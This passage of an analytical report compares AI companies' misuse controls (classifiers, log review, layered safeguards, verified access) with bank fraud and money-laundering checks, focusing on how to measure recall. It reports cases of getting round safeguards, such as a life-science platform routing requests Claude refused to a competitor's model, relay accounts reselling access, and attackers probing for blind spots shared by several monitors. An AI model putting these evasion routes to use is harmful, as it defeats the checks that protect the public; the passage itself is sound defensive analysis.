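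Clio can also expose gaps in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These percentages are at best a rough guide to recall, because they assume that the model's automated ratings are correct. A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got a harmful answer, since the assistant may have refused.

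Clio's main weakness is that it relies on patterns that repeat across conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, which is the case that matters most for weapons. They treat its clusters as leads for further investigation, and Anthropic did not take automatic action based on them alone.

### What came after Clio

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, which fills part of this gap. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across an account. Unlike Clio, which groups similar conversations from many people, it can connect different things that one person has done. Anthropic uses it to monitor computer use and possible hacking, and it can reveal an automated influence operation whose individual messages look acceptable.

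*Urania* (2025) builds on Clio by adding differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. It describes Clio's privacy protections as heuristic. A system like *Urania* suits the study of general trends, but it would be a poor tool for finding an offender because it is designed to hide individuals.

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from its enforcement staff, partners and public sources as well as from automated analysis. Its investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, check it against outside data about known threats, and watch social media and hacker forums. They then work out what the user was doing and, if there is enough evidence, who the user is.

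Part of that work is linking accounts. When investigators looked into the grant application that Opus 5 had drafted on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus, login records showed that the account shared infrastructure with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, investigators tied nine accounts to a team in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a search for weapons-related text would have missed those eight.

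The company can then warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. It also uses what it learned to improve its filters. Anthropic says it fed the findings of its weapons investigations into its safeguards, and it recently launched new classifiers to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and other weapons. Even if investigators found the original misuse too late to prevent it, the improved filters may block the next person who attempts something similar.

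### The chikungunya grant application

The investigation that led Anthropic to the platform for life scientists began with a blocked request. In May 2026 a user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and no licensed drug treats it. The application proposed gain-of-function research, in which scientists would genetically alter the virus to give it new or stronger properties. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request.

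Anthropic could have closed the case, since the user had obtained nothing. But staff investigated because the application described what looked like civilian research at a military institute. They found that the request would normally have come through the platform, many of whose users were virologists with links to civilian and military institutions.

The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid its customers' requests, but its developers used Claude for their own work through accounts outside that arrangement. In those accounts, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks. They had also built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

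Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had given the platform access, and shared its findings with the affected AI labs and government authorities. After the operator regained access, Claude helped edit written outputs from the chikungunya research. Anthropic infers from these outputs that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The classifier stopped Claude from helping with the application and gave investigators their lead. Only the investigation revealed that the request came from a network, and that the network had another model available to answer it. The investigation depended partly on luck, because if the developers had kept all their own work under zero data retention, Anthropic would have had little to read beyond the blocked request.

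### What companies publish about enforcement

Individual cases cannot show how much enforcement takes place. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives enforcement totals for January to June 2026, and its January edition (2026) covers the previous six months.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
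| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold. Appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse them, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

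In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that passes reports of child sexual abuse material to the police. More than four-fifths of these (12,614) came from hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known material and needs no analysis of a user's history. A classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children.

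OpenAI sent NCMEC many more reports: 126,597 in the same six months, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page gives no total for banned accounts, but OpenAI describes bans in its threat reports, one operation at a time. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) covers a February report in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations.

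### Why the counts do not measure recall

Calculating recall requires knowing how many offenders a company missed, but the published figures cover only those it caught. A company that bans 1,000 fraudsters has a recall of 91% if it missed 100 others and 10% if it missed 9,000, but the published count is 1,000 in both cases.

Anthropic's total also includes accounts that broke the terms of service or connected from an unsupported region, whether or not the user tried to do anything harmful with the model. And one person or organisation can hold many accounts. Anthropic's threat report describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts through which the Chinese company Alibaba reached Claude. Banning that pool adds thousands to the total but stops only one organisation, and only until it opens more accounts. A company that lets banned users return easily could report more bans than one that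 keeps them out.

The eightfold rise could therefore reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, a campaign against fake accounts or all four.

Child-safety reports have similar problems. In its figures for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it may file several reports about one user or piece of content, and that it also counts supplementary reports. OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but this does not show that it catches a larger share of offenders, because the two companies differ in their products and number of users.

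Reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act use standard templates, but their figures can still be hard to compare. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says that one piece of content can lead to several counted actions, that it records warnings as suspensions, and that the data may not be comparable across services or reporting periods.

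Successful appeals are also a poor measure of mistaken bans. The 42,000 overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the period, but this isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because some innocent users never appeal and some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

### Objections to log review

Nearly all the public evidence for log review comes from detected cases that companies chose to publish, and these cannot show how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found.

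Supporters can reply that a few cases are enough to show that log review finds things a filter misses, and the Moscow procurement case and the spam network do show that. To judge how often it does so, we need a more systematic search. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as good. This is better evidence than chosen cases because it includes the harmless results. But it covers only users Anthropic could associate with those institutions, and the more careful ones would have hidden the connection.

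A more damaging objection is that investigators often discover misuse after the model has already helped. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all of them. Before Anthropic banned the group, its members test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test seemed to have failed. They had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, so they could keep using it after the ban.

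Even here, the ban had some value, because the group still had a failed rocket to fix and two other missile programmes under way, and it had been using Claude in place of human software engineers. A long project gives investigators time to act and leaves much later work for a ban to disrupt. This argument does not apply to the orthopoxvirus application, which was complete about an hour after the user began.

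## The case for combining both and checking who the user is

Filters and log reviews tend to fail on different cases, so one option is to use both. A company could block requests in the few subjects where a single answer might contribute to mass casualties, search its logs for other misuse, and relax the blocks for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Anthropic (2026) takes roughly this position in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, arguing that stopping coordinated espionage takes more than blocking individual outputs. It aims to build, by January 2027, a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. How much such a combination adds depends on whether the controls miss different things and how hard the identity check is to fool.

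### Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic's October 2024 plan for vetting partners and monitoring stored conversations was part of a larger design, which it published alongside version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic planned four layers, so that each could catch misuse that had got past the others:

1. Access controls match the safeguards to the people expected to use the model in a given setting.
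2. Real-time classifiers score prompts and answers, and can interrupt an answer.
3. Asynchronous monitoring gives the answers a slower and more thorough check.
4. Rapid response deals with newly discovered jailbreaks.

Suppose someone finds a new way to disguise a question about nerve agents. The real-time classifier misses it and the user gets an answer. If the slower monitor later flags the exchange, staff begin the rapid-response procedure and try to patch the gap. If they can't do so at once, they change the model's standing instructions to make it more cautious. They also retrain the classifier on the new attack, test it, and share what they have learned with partners. The classifier should then block the next person who tries the same disguise. Staff handle reports from bug bounties and red-teamers the same way.

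The filter also gives investigators leads. In one case, a blocked grant application on chikungunya exposed a network of users.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy no longer lists the controls the company will need for future levels of capability, because Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic now thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its safeguards will hold against particular kinds of attacker. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises protections at least as robust as its existing ones. Its summary of the existing protections includes classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, but not asynchronous monitoring.

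For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends restrictions on what models will do "and/or" quick detection of violations, along with a strong case that users cannot reliably get around them. A developer could satisfy that wording with either method alone. Anthropic has described the four layers as a design, but its current policy does not require anyone to build all of them. The original policy was stricter in this respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it specified safeguards for each capability level and committed the company to pause development if it could not put them in place in time.

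### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Take two controls that each miss 10% of misuse. If their failures are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second control adds nothing and 10% gets through. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those cases that the second also misses

Companies rarely know how often the second control fails on cases the first has missed. Testing each control separately can show that each misses 10% of cases, but not how many cases both miss.

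Even a small blind spot shared by both controls greatly increases the share of misuse that gets past them. Suppose 5% of misuse looks so ordinary that no control reading the text can recognise it. If each control also independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, it misses 10% in total. Together the two miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3% of all misuse. A third control of the same kind would barely lower that figure, because it would miss the same 5%.

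| How the failures relate | Missed by two controls | Missed by three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% blind spot in common, otherwise independent | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. Two classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to miss similar kinds of misuse. Retraining the filter on what the monitor catches reduces the total missed, but a growing share of what still gets past the filter will be misuse that the monitor also misses. A single setting can also disable several layers, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

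An attacker who tries a hundred disguises and keeps the one that works is looking for the cases that every layer misses, so a miss rate measured on ordinary misuse will understate how often attackers get through.

The best remedy is to combine controls that use different information. Reviewers of logs can use the user's history, which isn't available to a filter that checks one conversation. An identity check relies on documents and organisations, so a cleverly worded prompt won't help anyone pass it.

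### Verified access to cyber and biology tools

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the tiers OpenAI added in April. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and existing members can get more access by giving further evidence that they are legitimate defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

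Approved members can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the standard model. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* gives the example of taking apart compiled software to see whether it is malicious. An attacker looking for a weakness might also ask the model to take software apart.

The identity check includes a government document and "know your customer" checks, the banking term for establishing who a client is. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, since 1 September 2026. Members without one go back to standard access. The passkey guards against a thief taking over a verified researcher's account and inheriting its privileges,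 a risk the document check cannot address.

Anthropic applies weaker blocks to vetted Mythos users than to the public using Fable, but it still logs what they do. According to its *Covered Models*, it normally stores prompts and answers from both model families for at least 30 days. A temporary exception lets some businesses use Fable without this storage, though the real-time classifiers still apply to them. The exception does not cover Mythos, so the users with the widest access remain subject to log review.

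Anthropic made a similar trade-off in version 2.0 of its policy. A system open to the public had to pass intensive red-teaming, but Anthropic would accept a combination of access controls and monitoring if the users were sufficiently trusted.

Vetting a user can help an AI company judge what that user does later, as customer due diligence does for a bank. If a firm approved to analyse malware starts asking how to make a biological virus more transmissible, the company can easily notice the change. With an anonymous account, it has no stated purpose to compare requests against. Anthropic borrowed the banking term "enhanced due diligence" for its plan to vet partners who needed its standard safeguards adjusted, whereas banks usually apply enhanced checks to customers they consider risky.

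Verification can remove a safeguard as well as add one. When a company exempts a verified user from its classifiers, it relies on the vetting and the logs instead. A malicious person who gets through the vetting then faces fewer obstacles than an anonymous member of the public.

### False and borrowed identities

Criminals get past banks' identity checks in several ways. The UK's National Economic Crime Centre, which coordinates the national response to fraud and money laundering, warns in its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* that they are using AI tools and synthetic identities, which typically mix real and invented personal details. In the same year, a partnership of more than 200 public and private members helped identify 1,638 new accounts associated with crime. UK banks have to check new customers, so many of the people behind those accounts had presumably passed a check or found someone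 who could.

Firms sometimes discover a false identity only after an account is open. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes new SARs Reporter Booklet* (2024) describes someone who used several new identities to claim benefits, set up companies and open accounts for laundering money. After a firm discovered fraudulent identity documents and asked for permission to close an account, the authorities obtained a restraint order on more than £30,000, which preserved some of the money.

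Borrowed identities are harder to detect because the documents are genuine. Money mules are people who let criminals move money through their accounts, and AMLP Forum's *NCA's July 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet exposes rapid crackdowns* mentions several cases involving students. The clue was rapid deposits and withdrawals, which a check at account opening could not have shown. The relay account that resold Claude to more than a dozen unrelated customers closely resembles these mule accounts. Anthropic could not have learned who was using the account by checking its owner, however carefully.

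Phone verification is weaker still. Criminals divert UK SIM cards in bulk and use them to receive the one-time passwords needed to open social media or messaging accounts that look British. Phone companies can disconnect the numbers, but the National Economic Crime Centre reports that the accounts often stay active. After Thai authorities seized a box of these cards near the border, British officials matched the serial numbers to suppliers, and phone companies shared the phone numbers with banks and technology firms through Stop Scams UK. Its members could then look for accounts opened with those numbers, which platforms would otherwise have kept treating as verified.

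These are all cases that somebody found, so they show how identity checks fail but not how often. They suggest that a check at sign-up needs later monitoring to support it. Even an imperfect check has some value, because it makes returning slower and more expensive for a banned user.

### Holding a payment while someone checks it

A bank does not always have to choose between stopping a payment and letting it through. UK law also provides for holding it.

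A UK firm that suspects it is about to handle the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for a "defence against money laundering", which is in effect consent to go ahead. A firm that goes ahead without it risks committing an offence itself. The agency has seven working days to decide. If it refuses, investigators get more time, which courts can extend. Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) explains that the extra time comes in periods of 31 days, up to 186 days.

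The table draws on the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2023-2024* and the agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* for 2024–25. It also uses summaries of the 2024–25 results in the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) and The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Each year runs from April to March.

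| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 859,905 | 872,048 | 866,616 |
| Requests for consent | 74,431 | 57,081 | 57,666 |
| Freezing, forfeiture and restraint orders | 1,639 | 1,785 | 2,048 |
| Money denied to suspects | £272.7m | £240.1m | £382.6m |
| Average time to a decision | 3.11 days | 3.11 days | 2.8 days |

Only about one report in fifteen came with a request for consent in 2024–25, so even in this system firms report most suspicions without asking to proceed. The Paypers notes that a single request accounted for more than £103 million of that year's record sum. Without it, the total would have risen by about 16% instead of 59%.

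In 2023–24 the National Crime Agency refused 2,881 requests, or 5% of the total. Authorities took immediate action against the money in 1,797 of these cases. The agency later granted consent in another 906, so nearly a third of the refused transactions went ahead after a longer wait. The agency cautions that some of those cases may have led to other police work that it cannot yet track.

The holds also revealed new suspects. In 1,804 of the refused cases, the agency knew of no earlier investigation, and 976 of those led to orders denying suspects £121 million. Money counts as denied even if it is only frozen while the authorities gather evidence. But a hold can sometimes undo the harm completely. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet July 2025* (2025) describes a case in which a firm wanted to drop a customer and pay out the remaining balance. The agency refused, investigators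 traced the money to a fraud in which criminals had redirected a company's invoice payments, and more than £30,000 went back to the victim.

Since 30 October 2024, UK payment firms have also been able to delay a payment when they suspect someone is deceiving the payer. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) sets out three conditions: the firm must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day, it must need more time to question the customer or someone else, and it may not hold the payment longer than necessary. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) puts the limit at 72 hours after the old deadline, the end of the next business day. *FG24/6*, guidance from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, also covers delays to incoming payments.

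Banks treat the customer differently under the two kinds of hold. In a money-laundering case the customer may be the criminal, so the bank tries not to reveal its suspicion. In a fraud case the customer is the likely victim and may be the best source of information. Linklaters' *UK plans to slow down payments where fraud is suspected* reports that the draft rules required firms to explain the delay, tell the customer how to get the payment released, and cover any interest or charges the delay caused. Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024) found that payment firms feared unintended consequences.

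An AI company can hold an answer in the same way, and OpenAI already does so while it runs further checks. During the hold, a reviewer can look at the account's history, which a filter has little time to do. A three-day wait would make a chat service useless, but it might be acceptable for a large automated job or an application for wider access. The further checks also have to produce new information, so running a similar classifier on the same text would add very little.

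### Who gets left out

Verified access favours people who can prove who they are and whom they work for. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a scientist may be unable to qualify because of the country they work in. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is requiring passkeys and tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

OpenAI can fairly reply that people outside the programme keep the standard service, and that individuals can apply without going through a company. This reply is persuasive only while the standard service is useful for their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, biologists without special access lost most of the help the model could give them in their own field. The more a company blocks, the more it owes people a fair way to qualify for an exemption.

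### Costs for smaller providers

A start-up may not be able to afford classifiers, investigators and identity checks. A law that required all three could entrench the largest companies, but if it exempted small providers, misusers could move to them, much as the banned life-science platform sent its biology prompts to more permissive models.

A workable compromise is to base the duties on danger. Anthropic recommends that rules on who must submit a risk analysis avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. UK banking offers some evidence that minor cases can be exempted with little loss. In January 2023 the government raised from £250 to £1,000 the amount below which banks and payment firms could operate an account without asking for consent. Requests fell by 23% the next year. The total denied to suspects also fell, but because of large cases. Among refused requests worth up to £500,000,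 the amount denied rose slightly, from £88.3 million to £90.9 million. The government raised the threshold again in July 2025, to £3,000.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. A £900 payment can do limited damage, but a small company could release a very dangerous model, so an exemption should depend on the model's capabilities, not its developer's size.

AI companies could also share some of the cost. Britain charges firms covered by its money-laundering rules a levy, which the UK government's *ECL Annual Report 2024-25* says was meant to raise £100 million a year, although it fell short in its first year. According to The Paypers, the levy has paid for nearly 400 additional investigators, analysts and other specialists. AI companies could fund a joint investigations team in the same way, which would help those too small to employ their own investigators.

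### Who answers for a miss

When there are several layers, the people running each one may assume that another will catch the problem. The same may happen when an AI model's answer passes through a developer, a cloud platform and the company that built the app.

Britain faced this problem with authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. One bank sends the payment and another receives it, so either could blame the other. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, and the sending and receiving firms share the liability. The firm that let the criminal open an account therefore has a financial reason to check its customers better. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent evaluation found lower fraud losses and a net benefit from the UK's policies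 on these scams in their first year.

This success has limits. UK Finance says in its 2026 report that authorised push payment scams grew by 19%, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%. The reimbursement rules do not cover every payment, so both findings could be correct, but shared liability has not stopped the scams from growing.

AI companies can assign some of the responsibility themselves. Anthropic makes one named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its policy. For its strongest models, it also applies the same storage and monitoring rules on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as on its own services. These measures make it clear who should be monitoring, but unlike the British rules, they do not require anyone to compensate the victim when that monitoring fails.

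## How much misuse each method catches

Recall, the share of misuse that a method catches, is hard to measure because it requires a count of the misuse that nobody saw. Finance has a figure that resembles recall for each method. British banks stop about 70% of attempted unauthorised payment fraud by value, while the United Nations has estimated that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. Much of this gap exists because the figures count different things. Some of it also exists because fraud victims usually tell the bank, while money launderers have no reason to report themselves.

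### Payment fraud that banks stop

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's permission, from authorised fraud, meaning push payment scams. In 2025 banks prevented £1,681 million of unauthorised fraud and failed to prevent £703 million:

share stopped = £1,681m / (£1,681m + £703m) = 70.5%

The figures come directly from banks and card companies, which use common definitions. In 2025, they stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value and 70% of attempted fraud in online, mobile and telephone banking. They stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud, perhaps because cheques take longer to clear, which gives banks more time to check them. The same calculation for cards gives 61% in 2016, so banks have improved. But criminals also attempted about a fifth more card fraud by value in 2025 than in 2016,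 so losses fell by only 4%.

The 70% is a share of money, and the share of attempts could be quite different. UK Finance counts a case only if someone lost money, so it has no count of failed attempts to compare with the 3.8 million successful ones. If a bank faced ten fraudulent payments of £1,000 and ninety of £50, and stopped only the ten large ones, it would prevent 69% of the fraud by value but 10% by number. Card criminals seem to be moving towards smaller sums, since the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. An AI company could likewise count harmful requests equally or weight them by the damage they could do, but it has no unit like pounds for measuring that damage.

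The prevented amount also depends on judgement, because a declined payment never becomes a loss. If a bank mistakes an honest purchase for fraud and nobody corrects the error, the purchase may be counted in the total. Three attempts with one stolen card could also add more to the total than the thief would have managed to steal.

The 70% excludes authorised fraud, which cost victims £576 million in 2025. If banks had stopped no authorised fraud, they would have stopped 57% of both kinds of fraud combined. The true share is higher, but nobody can calculate it because UK Finance gives no overall figure for how much authorised fraud banks stopped.

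These scams are hard to block because the real customer makes the payment. Banks can catch some scams that divert a genuine payment, for example by checking that the name on the receiving account matches the intended payee, and losses from scams of this type fell in 2025. But losses from scams in which the seller, investment or romantic partner was fake from the start rose by 35%. A victim who believes in an investment tends to ignore warnings, and the first payments are often too small to look unusual.

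### Payments with and without a second check

Strong customer authentication makes the payer prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), compares card payments with and without this check. Within the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus three neighbours), payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. When the shop's payment firm was outside the EEA, the rate without the check was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

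If the two groups of payments were equally risky to begin with, these ratios would show how much fraud the check stops:

share stopped = 1 − (fraud rate with the check / fraud rate without it)

If the groups were equally risky, a ratio of two would mean that the check stops half of the fraud, and a ratio of three would mean two-thirds. But payment firms choose when to apply the check, so the risks differ. For credit transfers, the authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate. The EBA and ECB explain that firms use the check mainly on larger and riskier transfers, while the exemptions cover safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

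The card comparison may be biased in either direction. Most in-person payments without the check are contactless purchases, which have very little fraud, so the check looks less useful than it is. Some other payments without the check, such as those a merchant starts under a standing agreement, have high fraud rates for reasons that may have little to do with its absence.

One exemption lets firms skip the second check on a remote card payment if their own analysis scores it as low risk. In 2024 these payments had fraud rates of 0.08–0.09% by value, almost the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments, so they were not noticeably safer. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may target payments likely to qualify for an exemption. An AI company that sends only high-scoring requests to its better classifier gives attackers the same incentive to aim for a low first score.

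Authentication also does little when a criminal has persuaded the account holder to pay. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. In Britain, criminals also talk customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that authentication relies on.

### Criminal money that authorities seize

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) gives the best-known estimate for money laundering. It estimates that authorities seize and freeze less than 1% of illicit money worldwide, and probably around 0.2%.

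The total behind this percentage is itself an estimate. UNODC reviewed earlier studies and settled on $1.6 trillion laundered in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's GDP. The International Monetary Fund had previously given a range of 2–5%, as UN News (2011) notes, so the total could be nearly twice as large or about a quarter smaller. Drug Policy Facts quotes a narrower estimate from the UNODC study, that about $580 billion was available for laundering through the financial system. Seizures equal to 0.2% of $1.6 trillion would be $3.2 billion, or about 0.6% of that smaller total, so the share stays below 1% in each case.

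Authorities in EU countries provisionally seized or froze about €2.4 billion a year from 2010 to 2014 and finally confiscated about €1.2 billion, against estimated criminal proceeds of €110 billion, according to Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016). Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) put the effect of anti-money-laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1% and estimated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

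| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | Unauthorised payments that banks stopped | Unauthorised fraud attempted in the UK | 70% |
| Europol | Assets frozen | Estimated criminal proceeds in the EU | 2.2% |
| Europol | Assets finally confiscated | Estimated criminal proceeds in the EU | 1.1% |
| UNODC | Assets seized and frozen | Estimated money laundered worldwide | Under 1% |
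| Pol | Effect of anti-money-laundering policy | Criminal finances worldwide | Under 0.1% |

### Why 70% and 1% are not comparable

A bank's monitoring is only the first step towards confiscation. Someone at the bank has to report the money, investigators have to take up the report, a court may have to freeze the assets, and a later court has to confiscate them. Suppose that banks report 30% of laundered money, investigators pursue a tenth of what banks report, authorities freeze three-tenths of that, and courts confiscate half of what is frozen:

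0.30 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.45%

Suppose instead that banks report only 3%, but investigators pursue all of it. The result is again 0.45%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the confiscation rate can be below 1% whether banks' monitoring is fairly good or very poor. Some money is also confiscated without any help from banks' monitoring, such as cash that police find in a drug raid.

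Confiscation figures also leave out other benefits, such as banks turning away launderers, or launderers giving up because moving the money has become too expensive.

The fraud figure, by contrast, covers only the first step. When a bank declines a payment, the thief is still free and can try another card. The two figures would be comparable if the fraud figure measured the share of stolen money that authorities later recovered from criminals, or if the laundering figure measured the share of laundered payments that banks flag, which nobody knows.

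The raw gap therefore exaggerates the advantage of blocking, though it is impossible to say by how much. It still supports the narrower conclusion that blocking a payment protects the money immediately, while a report protects it only if several other organisations act in time. The corresponding mistake for AI misuse would be to compare the share of harmful requests a filter stops with the share of offenders the police eventually arrest.

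### Victims who supply the answers

The second reason for the gap is that card fraud produces labels, which are records of whether a given payment was fraud. Cardholders complain about charges they did not make, so the bank can count the frauds its software missed and train the software on them.

Money laundering has no such complainant. The customer is often the offender, and the victims of the original crime don't know which account the money passed through. A bank that files a suspicious activity report may never learn whether its suspicion was right. If it trains its software on past reports, the software learns to flag the kinds of activity staff already found suspicious, and the bank may see good results while still missing laundering that its staff never suspected.

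Authorised fraud is somewhere in between. The victim usually complains eventually, but UK Finance warns that people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a scam, so many of the cases in the 2025 figures probably began earlier. A bank that measured its recall on last month's payments would count scams that victims hadn't yet noticed as legitimate payments, and would overestimate the share of fraud it catches.

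Blocked requests are hard to label as misuse or legitimate use, because the AI company may never learn whether a block prevented anything. When a bank stops a payment, the cardholder can confirm whether they made it. But a user blocked from asking about a toxin is unlikely to admit to planning a poisoning, and a dishonest user's protest sounds much like an honest researcher's.

There are ways to estimate recall without victims. A company can plant test cases, as red-teamers do, but the result then depends on the testers' skill. Or it can compare two controls that work separately:

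estimated recall of the filter = cases both controls found / cases the log search found

Suppose a filter flags 200 real cases of misuse and a separate log search finds 100, of which the filter had already flagged 60. The filter's estimated recall is 60%, which implies about 333 cases in total. This estimate assumes that the cases found by the log search are typical of all misuse. If another 100 cases look so ordinary that neither control can detect them, the total is 433 and the filter's actual recall is 46%. Comparing two controls that miss the same kinds of cases therefore overstates the recall of both.

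### Which AI misuse comes with a complaint

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) groups misuse into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Most of these have victims, but the victims rarely know an AI model was involved. The table adds stolen accounts, the kind of misuse most like card fraud. Nobody has measured how often AI companies hear about each kind, so the last column is a rough judgement.

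| Misuse | Who may notice | Does the AI company hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account or API key | The customer who pays for the usage | Often, and fairly soon |
| Distillation | The AI company itself | Sometimes |
| Scams | The victim, perhaps much later | Rarely, because victims tell their bank or the police |
| Hacking | The organisation under attack | Rarely, because the attacker's tools are hard to trace |
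| Influence operations and surveillance | Outside researchers, occasionally | Very rarely |
| Biological and conventional weapons | Possibly nobody before a test or an attack | Very rarely |

Measured recall will therefore be most reliable for misuse like account theft and least reliable for weapons, where a miss could do the most harm. A company can't wait for complaints about biological weapons to find out how good its filter is, so it has to rely on red-teaming, and the people it employs may not be the best attackers. thezvi (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

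Known child sexual abuse material is unusual because its digital fingerprints already label it. In principle, the organisations that hold this material could use it to test the recall of a classifier like Anthropic's, which is meant to detect new material, although newly made images may differ from older ones.

For scams, the labels exist, but banks hold them. UK Finance says that two-thirds of authorised push payment fraud begins online, and it worked with a major platform to test whether sharing intelligence could improve advert screening. Detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. This was only one trial, UK Finance gives few details, and it wants technology firms to take more responsibility for fraud. But AI companies could try the same approach. A bank could pass on the messages a scammer sent to a victim, and the AI company could search its logs for the account that generated them.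 Each match would reveal a scam the company had missed, and with enough matches it could begin to estimate its recall.

### Pooling what several banks see

A bank may also miss laundering because it sees only part of the scheme. If criminals move money through five accounts at five banks, each bank may see only an ordinary deposit and withdrawal. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has run two projects to test whether combining what the banks see helps detect laundering.

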